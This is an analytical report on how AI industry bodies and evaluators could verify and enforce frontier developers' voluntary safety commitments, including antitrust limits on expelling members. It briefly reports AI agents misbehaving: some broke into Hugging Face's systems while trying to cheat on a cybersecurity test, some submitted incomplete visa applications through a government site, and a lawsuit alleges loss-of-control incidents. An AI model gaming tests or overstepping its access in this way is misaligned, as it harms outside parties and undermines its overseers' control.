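The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. Wang and colleagues used the membership list of 31 December 2024. In the detailed scores, the members together satisfied 134 of a possible 180 indicators, or 74.4 per cent. The other ten companies satisfied 122 of a possible 300, or 40.7 per cent (39.7 if Palantir scored zero on model weights). The lowest-scoring members, Amazon and Meta, each scored 66.7 per cent, while IBM, the highest-scoring non-member, scored 53.3.

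This could suggest that belonging to an industry body makes companies keep their word. But the members also differ from the rest in when they signed:

| Companies | Signed | Forum member | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 74.4% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 36.7% |
| Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 44.6% |
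| Apple | July 2024 | No | 13.3% |

Every Forum member signed in the first round, perhaps because these companies were already doing much of what the White House wanted. Inflection is the only first-round signer that stayed outside the Forum. Its low score is weak evidence that membership matters more than the date of signing, because it is a single company and much smaller than the other six.

Company size and type of business could explain much of the gap. The Forum's members build many of the most advanced models and can afford large teams to test them and write up the results. Adobe and Salesforce mainly sell business software, and some of the commitments hardly apply to them. A company that publishes a long technical report on its latest model will satisfy many of the indicators whether or not it belongs to an industry body.

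Membership also earned some points directly. One indicator was whether a company belonged to a forum that shares information about risks, and Wang and colleagues scored it largely by Forum membership. Without that indicator, members would average 73.6 per cent and the others 41.7 per cent, so it accounts for only about two percentage points of the gap of nearly 34.

A study that scored companies before and after they joined the Forum could separate the effect of membership from a selection effect. The four founders set up the Forum in the same month as they signed the commitments, so the effects of joining and signing are hard to separate for them. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, ten months after signing, so researchers could compare what they disclosed before and after joining. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so their scores can't be used for this comparison.

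Even if such a study found an improvement, the threat of exclusion might not be the cause. The Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies meet their voluntary commitments, and those reports may have helped its members improve.

### What expert graders can find

Researchers can also ask experts to judge companies' conduct as a whole. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology published in July, covers nine companies. Seven outside experts graded them in six areas, using 37 indicators. Their evidence came from public documents and a survey of the companies, and ran up to 3 June 2026. The experts decided how much weight each indicator deserved, and the institute averaged their grades. The final column of this table uses information from Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even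 as capabilities grow*:

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
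| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The experts called this moving the goalposts.

When a company weakens its published safety framework, the change is easy to detect because anyone can compare the old and new versions. It is harder to call the change a breach, since companies generally reserve the right to revise their frameworks. A company that skipped a test required by its current framework without disclosing it would clearly be breaking its commitment, but experts working from public documents would probably never find out.

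The grades warrant some caution. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, perhaps because careful companies are more willing to answer or because answering gives the experts more to reward. The Future of Life Institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the seven experts disagreed before their grades were averaged. Axios notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need.

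A company can also get a bad grade without breaking a promise. The experts considered matters on which a company may have promised nothing, such as military work and performance on safety benchmarks. DeepSeek failed, but it had signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. An industry body could use the Index to decide whom to investigate, but it would need more specific evidence to expel a member.

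### Who published the frameworks promised at Seoul

The promise companies made at Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework is unusually easy to check, because a company either publishes a document or doesn't. The Index covers seven of the sixteen original signatories. Of these, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published frameworks by June 2026. Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, had not. The Future of Life Institute advised Mistral to publish a "full" framework, so it is unclear whether Mistral had published a partial one.

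The count of five out of seven leaves out the other nine signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft and Samsung Electronics, because the Index doesn't cover them. The count is also from mid-2026, and the deadline was the Paris summit of February 2025, so some of the five may have been late. Still, Z.ai was more than a year overdue, and anyone could establish that without special access.

Checking what a framework contains takes more judgment. At Seoul, companies promised to explain what they would do if a model reached one of their danger thresholds. The experts found that xAI had no procedure connecting its thresholds to decisions about releasing a model, so it may have broken this promise even though it published a framework. They also found that published frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or didn't make clear who had the authority to stop a release. These gaps would make it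 difficult to show that a company had violated its own framework.

### Auditors who report to the board

Six companies agreed under the White House Accord of September 2026 to appoint external auditors, who could examine evidence that the public never sees. An auditor might discover, for example, that a monitoring tool had been down for a month while training continued.

The Accord gives the auditors no specific right of access, so how much they see will depend on what each company agrees to show them. They may also fail to notice that a monitor checks for the wrong things if it works as the company intended.

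The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the text in The Western Journal does not require anyone to tell the public, the government or the other signatories. A company could therefore breach the Accord, correct the fault and remain in good standing because nobody outside knew.

Some of this may change, as the signatories agreed to meet to set standards, which could include rules for auditors. The federal government has also formed a working group on implementing the Accord, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any AI wrongdoing. It is unclear whether he would count a broken voluntary promise as wrongdoing.

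### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check that the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and study both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. Unlike those supervisors, who have legal powers, embedded evaluators are there at the company's invitation.

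In October 2026, Anthropic began hosting a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Their access should still let them notice many kinds of broken promise, such as a skipped test or a safeguard that was documented but never implemented.

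METR will publish its results, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Under the terms NDTV describes, Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted text. These terms are strong for a voluntary arrangement, and they seem to have taken some bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

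Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one of Anthropic's risk reports, but needs the company's approval to publish, so the public might never hear about a broken commitment it found. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, for its evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it. An evaluator that hopes to keep a large client has a reason to go easy on it, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

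OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control over them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them.

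These assessments cover how OpenAI's models behave and the safeguards on them, whereas Amodei's proposal also covers the company's own conduct. Apollo could conclude that a model was dangerous, for instance, and still have no way of knowing whether OpenAI had kept a promise to tell the government about it.

The evaluators' access to staff is also limited. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would discourage employees who want to report a broken promise. OpenAI replied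 that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

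The programme may itself fall short of a commitment. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", and Mowshowitz argues that these terms don't provide it. He could argue this only because OpenAI and Apollo had published their terms. But OpenAI describes the programme as a first phase, and Altman didn't define employee-like access, so his critics can show a gap between the promise and the practice but can't prove a breach.

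Even with better access, evaluators may have too much evidence to read. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They had six days on site in total, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A longer stay would help, but evaluators will probably keep using AI to search AI companies' records, and may miss breaches as a result.

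### Incident reports

The American government is also working on a system for developers to tell it about breaches, hacks and similar problems. Clayton's task force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, has 120 days to make its recommendations. The task force is considering making such reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The safety chapter of the EU code already commits its signatories to similar reports.

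Clayton cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026. An event like this leaves traces outside the company, so others may notice it even if the developer stays silent. Incident reports are much less useful for detecting a broken promise that has not yet caused harm. A developer that released a model without finishing its safety tests would have no incident to report if the model behaved well.

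An incident also doesn't prove a breach, since a developer can follow its framework carefully and still have an accident. A body that expelled members for every incident would punish them for bad luck and encourage them to hide accidents. A large number of incidents is more suggestive of a breach. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro, and the state's attorney general blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. If the case goes to trial, the court could order OpenAI to hand over internal documents, which an industry body can do only if its members have agreed to it.

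Incident reports would go to governments. The Accord's auditors report to company boards, and the embedded evaluators report to the companies and, in part, to the public. None of these arrangements appears to give an industry body the right to see the findings. If the Frontier Model Forum wanted to discipline a member, it would have to rely on published reports, the press or whatever the member chose to admit.

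## What AI industry bodies can do to a member that breaks its word

If a member of the Frontier Model Forum were publicly shown to have skipped a safety test it had promised to run, the other members could criticise it, but it is unclear whether they could do much more. The Forum has published its conditions for admitting companies but does not appear to have published any rule for suspending or expelling them. There is also no known case of an industry body excluding an AI developer for any reason.

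The Forum's bylaws may contain a disciplinary procedure that outsiders haven't seen. It could still deter members, who would know about it. But journalists and officials can't press the Forum to follow a procedure they have never read, so its board could more easily decide not to act.

### Joining the Frontier Model Forum and staying in it

The Forum had the same six members in April 2026 as at the end of 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page set out three conditions for joining in 2024:

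1. A company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
2. It must have a record of working on safety. This means publicly acknowledging that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publishing guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, supporting outside research and evaluations, and showing that its safety reviews may delay or suspend a model's deployment.
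3. It must take part in the Forum's workshops and other activities, and commit to funding its safety work for at least three years.

A company that withdrew its safety guidelines altogether would no longer meet the second condition, but it would be hard to show that a lesser breach violated it. The reviews only have to be able to delay a model, so a company that overruled its reviewers to release one on time could argue that it still qualified. The conditions also concern applicants, and set no consequence for a member that stops meeting them.

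The *AI Safety Index* reports that four of the six have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. The Forum doesn't seem to have taken any public action against them, and if each member had one vote, the four could block any such action.

For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. This standard rises as models improve, but the safety condition stays the same. If the Forum applied both conditions to existing members, a company could lose its membership more easily because its models fell behind than because it took shortcuts on safety.

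The Forum's operating board, made up of company representatives, would probably make any decision about a member. At the Forum's launch in 2023, its founders also planned an advisory board to guide its strategy, according to Access Partnership's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic launch industry body for advanced AI*. Advisers from outside the industry might judge members more neutrally, but the Forum's summary of its governance mentions only the operating board and an executive director, Chris Meserole.

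### What an expelled member would lose

An expelled company would lose its seat on the board and its say in the safety practices that the Forum recommends. It would probably miss the information more. In March 2025 the member firms signed an agreement to share three kinds, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* page describes:

- vulnerabilities in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data;
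- threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to steal a model or tamper with it;
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

An early warning about a jailbreak could spare a developer an embarrassing incident. But the largest developers have their own testing and security teams, and independent researchers publish many jailbreaks anyway. There is no public estimate of what the shared information is worth to a member. The Forum publishes its technical reports on its website, so an expelled company could still read them.

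The Forum might also be reluctant to withhold the information. Suppose Google discovers a prompt that makes several companies' models explain how to produce a dangerous virus, and one of those companies is no longer a member. Warning that company would protect the public, so most people who work on AI safety would presumably want to do it. But if the Forum always shared such warnings with former members, companies would lose little by leaving.

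### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI has more than a hundred partners, so it could afford to lose one company's contributions. Its board includes representatives of non-profit organisations as well as companies, and the non-profit representatives have no reason to fear that competitors might later use an exclusion as a precedent against their own organisations. In principle, both features make the Partnership more likely to exclude a member after a proven breach.

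But an excluded company would lose little more than the chance to help write the Partnership's guidance and the goodwill that comes from association with respected charities and universities. The Partnership publishes that guidance, on subjects such as synthetic media and the safe deployment of AI models, for anyone to use, so a former partner could go on following it, or claiming to. The Partnership also doesn't appear to have published an expulsion rule. Its partners agree to broad principles, such as trying to ensure that AI benefits as many people as possible, which would rarely give it clear grounds for expelling anyone.

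### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis's proposal of July 2026 could eventually have given an industry body much more power. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that developers would at first share their models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would create benchmarks for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks.

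Under Hassabis's plan, the voluntary reviews could later become a condition of selling a model. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) contrasts this gradual approach with that of Dario Amodei, who wanted a federal agency able to block releases from its first day. In the early years of Hassabis's plan, a developer that refused a review would lose, at most, the customers who cared about it. Once reviews became mandatory, refusing one could keep its model off the American market. A private body couldn't make reviews mandatory alone, and Hassabis proposed that the federal government oversee the body.

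He hoped to launch the body by the end of the year. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing one before Amodei called for coordination on testing and auditing in September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. They too wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration, as Stan reports. The three companies then went ahead with plans for their own body. Their working group has considered several well-known people as chief executive.

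The tentatively named Standards Authority for Frontier AI would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its three founding companies have not said whether it could fine or suspend a member or publish an adverse finding. The most detailed accounts of the plan date from late September 2026, and none of the companies appears to have announced a launch by early December.

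Certification is the most promising of these tasks for enforcement, because the Authority could withdraw an auditor's certificate if the auditor approved a careless developer. An audit firm with several AI clients would have a lot to lose, even if each developer was willing to risk its own membership. This would work only if customers or officials insisted on certified auditors, because a developer could otherwise hire an uncertified one.

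The Authority may also come too late to influence the first appointments of auditors. The six signatories of the White House Accord agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The signatories will also develop standards together, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. Three of them (Meta, Nvidia and xAI) are not among the Authority's founders. A developer that disliked the Authority's standards could therefore claim to be following the Accord's instead.

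Other companies may not want the Authority's approval. In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety (The Straits Times). Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the new body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). If large developers such as Meta stay out, customers will be less likely to take a company's absence as a sign of carelessness.

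### Why FINRA can bar a broker

FINRA writes rules for brokerage firms, licenses the people who work in them, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It can demand documents and testimony from brokers and bar those who refuse. A similar power would let an AI industry body see the internal test records that developers now keep private.

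If FINRA's staff think a broker has cheated a customer, they can file a complaint with a panel, which usually consists of a hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine the broker, suspend them, or bar them from working for any FINRA member. It can also expel a firm. The losing side can appeal within FINRA, and the broker or firm can then appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a federal court.

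A barred broker has almost nowhere else to work in the industry. The duty to belong to FINRA comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as amended, so members can't resign to escape a penalty and carry on with the same business. The Act also requires FINRA to be able to expel members and to follow a fair procedure when it disciplines them.

An AI developer expelled from the Standards Authority could go on selling the same model to the same customers, because no American law requires it to belong. Members could sign contracts agreeing to accept the Authority's penalties, and a court might enforce those contracts. But they would bind only the companies that chose to sign, and those companies would presumably ask for a right to resign.

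Even FINRA can't always expel a member quickly. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm through an expedited procedure before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. The court thought that letting a private body put a firm out of business without that review was probably unconstitutional. If Congress gave an AI body similar powers, that body might also need an agency's approval before excluding a developer, and the developer could release its model in the meantime.

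The four organisations differ most in what they could take away:

| Body | What a member could lose | Who would decide | Published rule on expulsion | Does the law require membership? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Board seat, shared warnings, say in recommended practices | Probably a board of members' representatives | None apparent | No |
| Partnership on AI | Part in writing guidance, association with respected partners | Probably a board that includes non-profits | None apparent | No |
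| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Not yet announced | Not yet announced | None | No |
| FINRA | Right to do most securities business with the public | A hearing panel, with appeals to a federal agency and the courts | Yes | Yes, for most brokerage firms |

### A body that could call a pause

An industry body could also ask members to stop work when one of them discovers a danger. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, propose a scheme with five steps:

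1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. The developers analyse the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily and the public puts pressure on those that don't. In the strongest, the law requires developers to run the tests and pause if a model fails. In between, developers could agree with one another in advance to pause under certain conditions, or could all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models failed the auditor's tests.

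An industry body could run the agreement among developers. It would choose the tests, collect the results, tell members when to stop and decide when they could start again. A member that kept working after being told to stop would be breaking a clear promise, and the others could expel it.

If developers paused together, each would lose less money by admitting that it had found something dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that a two-month pause would cost a developer $2 billion if it stopped alone, mostly because customers would switch to its rivals, but might cost only $500 million if the rivals stopped too. The developer would then gain much less by hiding the result, so under the formula for deterrence, a smaller penalty could keep it honest.

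The other developers, by contrast, would have to stop work because of a danger in somebody else's model, and one that secretly continued could gain two months on all its competitors. A member could also avoid causing a pause by testing its own models badly. The body would therefore need common tests and a way to inspect members' training runs, as well as the power to expel members. It would also have to settle arguments about which work was "related" to the danger. For instance, if one company's chatbot proved good at designing viruses, another company might insist that its coding model was unrelated.

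Alaga and Schuett consider the scheme promising but warn that it could violate antitrust law, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back their research and products.

### When rivals may exclude a firm

American competition law limits what an industry body can do to its members and to outsiders. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those that fix prices, as automatically illegal, or illegal "per se". They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by weighing whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps it.

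Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Texas, didn't belong to the New York Stock Exchange but relied on private wires to its members' offices. The exchange ordered its members to disconnect him, and gave him no notice, explanation or hearing. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that such a collective refusal would ordinarily be illegal per se. The exchange's duty under federal securities law to regulate its members might have justified the order, but the exchange could not rely on that duty after denying Silver a fair procedure.

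A planned body without government oversight would be in a weaker position than the exchange because it could not cite such a duty. But its members might also have less power over an excluded firm, which matters because of a later case.

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) concerned a purchasing cooperative of about a hundred office-supply retailers in the north-western United States that had expelled a member, Pacific Stationery, without notice or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative but no longer received a share of its profits, so its supplies in effect cost more than its competitors'. The Supreme Court refused to treat the expulsion as illegal per se. To get that treatment, a plaintiff must show that the association has market power (roughly, enough control of a market to raise prices or shut out competition) or exclusive access to something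 firms need to compete, and Pacific had shown neither.

The Court also said the lack of a hearing did not make the expulsion illegal. Fair procedure had been essential in *Silver* because the exchange's defence depended on the securities law. A private cooperative with little power could expel a member abruptly without violating the Sherman Act, though it might still break its own rules.

The Frontier Model Forum could probably expel a member under this standard because, although its members are powerful companies, a developer doesn't need the Forum's warnings or workshops to sell AI. Askell and colleagues' suggestion of rewarding responsible developers with early access to computing hardware would carry more legal risk. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all run large cloud services, agreed not to rent computing power to an expelled developer, a court might well find that they had cut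 a competitor off from something essential.

An AI industry body can most easily defend expelling a member in court when expulsion does the member little harm. As membership becomes more valuable, the threat of expulsion deters members more but also attracts closer legal scrutiny. The body could still win under antitrust law's rule of reason if the member had broken a clear standard and the expulsion protected the value of a safety label that customers relied on. Notice, a hearing and an independent panel would help to show that the other members weren't simply trying to get rid of a competitor, but they would also delay the penalty and so make it a weaker deterrent.

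A safety motive may not protect an industry body from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had prohibited its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was undesirable. An AI body would face a similar difficulty if it expelled a developer simply for releasing models faster than other members wanted. It would have a better case if the developer had falsely claimed to have completed the body's safety tests.

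A 2004 US law gives standards organisations some antitrust protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to their standards work, and an organisation that has notified the authorities can limit its liability to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. To qualify, an organisation needs open procedures, a balance of interests and an appeals process. A body run by three dominant developers might struggle to show that balance. The protection also doesn't cover the companies that take part.

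### The Global Alliance for Responsible Media

A lawsuit can lead an industry body to close before a court decides whether it did anything wrong. The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade association, set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media in 2019 to help advertisers avoid advertising next to harmful content. On 6 August 2024, the social network X sued the federation and several of its members, alleging that they had conspired through the Alliance to withhold billions of dollars in advertising. Two days later, the federation said it was discontinuing the Alliance. It denied wrongdoing but said the allegations had drained the Alliance's limited resources.

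X complained about customers who stopped buying from it, whereas an AI developer expelled from the Forum would be complaining about its competitors. An AI body would probably have richer backers than the Alliance did, since Google or Microsoft could easily pay for years of litigation. But the body's staff and smaller members might be less willing to fight a lawsuit, and a member that expects one has another reason to vote against expulsion. If the Standards Authority admitted and later expelled xAI, which Musk also controls, the other members would know that his companies were willing to sue.

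### The dispute over an exemption

AI executives have asked for protection from such lawsuits. In September 2026 Amodei said a limited antitrust exemption would help AI companies work together on safety, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Others seem to have asked for more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

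They have some reason to worry. On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development, subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes the complaint, which accuses the companies of illegally agreeing to slow development and cites Amodei's call for "coordinated pacing" and other executives' public support for it. The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove an agreement from public statements alone. It would be much easier if the members of an industry body had signed a promise to pause together and expel anyone who refused.

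Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, suspects the companies want protection from competitors. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing law was enough to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate safety work doesn't need an exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao called the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Some smaller technology companies fear that an exemption would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

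Their concern is reasonable, since an exemption could let the leading developers write standards that only they could afford to meet, then exclude cheaper rivals that fell short. But Kanter's argument is stronger for sharing information about threats than for agreeing on when to release models. Two companies that warn each other about a jailbreak face little legal risk. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and much of what the Frontier Model Forum's members share is similar. An agreement about release timing is much closer to an ordinary restraint on competition, even if the companies are sincere about safety.

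Many antitrust specialists would prefer official guidance to an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked unnamed experts about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed a formal exemption, but the most common view was that guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought the engineers' case might prevent agencies from excusing harm to competition on safety grounds at all. The Chamber doesn't say how many experts answered, so the results show a range of informed opinion better than how common each view is in the profession. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over an exemption suggests.

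Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September that the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidelines to cover AI. Perfil reports that he offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but said that none had yet asked.

A developer could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The founders of the Standards Authority could submit their expulsion rules for review before they had anyone in mind to expel. A favourable letter would reassure members and would probably help them in court. But as Mondaq notes, such guidance governs only the agencies' own enforcement decisions. An expelled developer or a state attorney general could still sue.

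## Industry codes with little threat of exclusion

AI industry bodies don't appear to have expelled any members, so evidence of how firms behave when expulsion is unlikely has to come from older industries. One especially closely studied example is the American chemical industry, whose main trade association made a safety and environmental code compulsory for members in 1989. The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the code, but more than ten years later it had not expelled any.

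### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. Industry polls found that most Americans, apart from those living within a few miles of a plant, didn't distinguish individual companies from the industry, so a well-run company could suffer for a competitor's accident. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, as King and Lenox recount in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

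Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, distribution, and relations with customers and neighbours. They listed practices for firms to follow without setting the results firms had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify how much. King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

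Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the firm had to check the report. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

At first the board could hardly have expelled the worst performers, because it didn't know who they were. Only a consultant saw each firm's results, according to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to put all the codes into practice, and let one of its committees see which firms were falling behind. Board members and staff then urged those firms to do more, and some reportedly resigned. In June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and show them the ranking.

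The resignations suggest that even mild pressure can drive out firms that don't want to improve. Nash writes that trade associations constantly worry about keeping members, which helps explain why this one put so little pressure on them.

### Why careless firms want to join

A safety programme suffers from adverse selection when the firms most eager to join are the least desirable members. This can happen when outsiders can't tell which members follow the rules, because a careless firm can then use its membership to look careful.

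Suppose, with invented figures, that membership of a safety programme is worth $6 million a year to a firm in extra sales and lower legal costs. Every member pays $4 million a year in fees and administrative costs. Following the rules would cost a careful firm another $1 million, because it already does most of what they require, and a careless firm another $8 million.

| Firm | Expected benefit | Fees and administration | Cost of following the rules | Gain from joining |
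|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful firm | $6 million | $4 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Careless firm that follows the rules | $6 million | $4 million | $8 million | −$6 million |
| Careless firm that ignores them, with no expulsions | $6 million | $4 million | None | $2 million |
| Careless firm that ignores them, with a 50% chance of expulsion | $3 million | $4 million | None | −$1 million |

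If the programme never expels anyone, a careless firm gains twice as much from joining as a careful one. If it expels half of the careless firms before they benefit, careless firms lose money by joining and stay out. Expulsion deters them here only because firms have to pay to join, since a careless firm would have nothing to lose by trying if joining were free.

The programme can also lose its careful members. Suppose 30 careful firms and 10 careless ones have joined, and customers learn that only three quarters of members follow the rules. If the benefit of membership falls by a quarter, to $4.5 million, a careful firm would lose $500,000 a year by staying, so it leaves. A careless firm still gains $500,000 and stays, at least until customers realise that only careless firms are left.

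King and Lenox found that in 1990 a firm was more likely to belong to Responsible Care if its plants polluted more than others of the same size in the same line of business. Members also tended to be in dirtier parts of the industry. But over the next six years there was no sign that cleaner firms were leaving or that dirty ones were rushing to join. The association's lobbying may have been enough to keep careful firms in. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to belong, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

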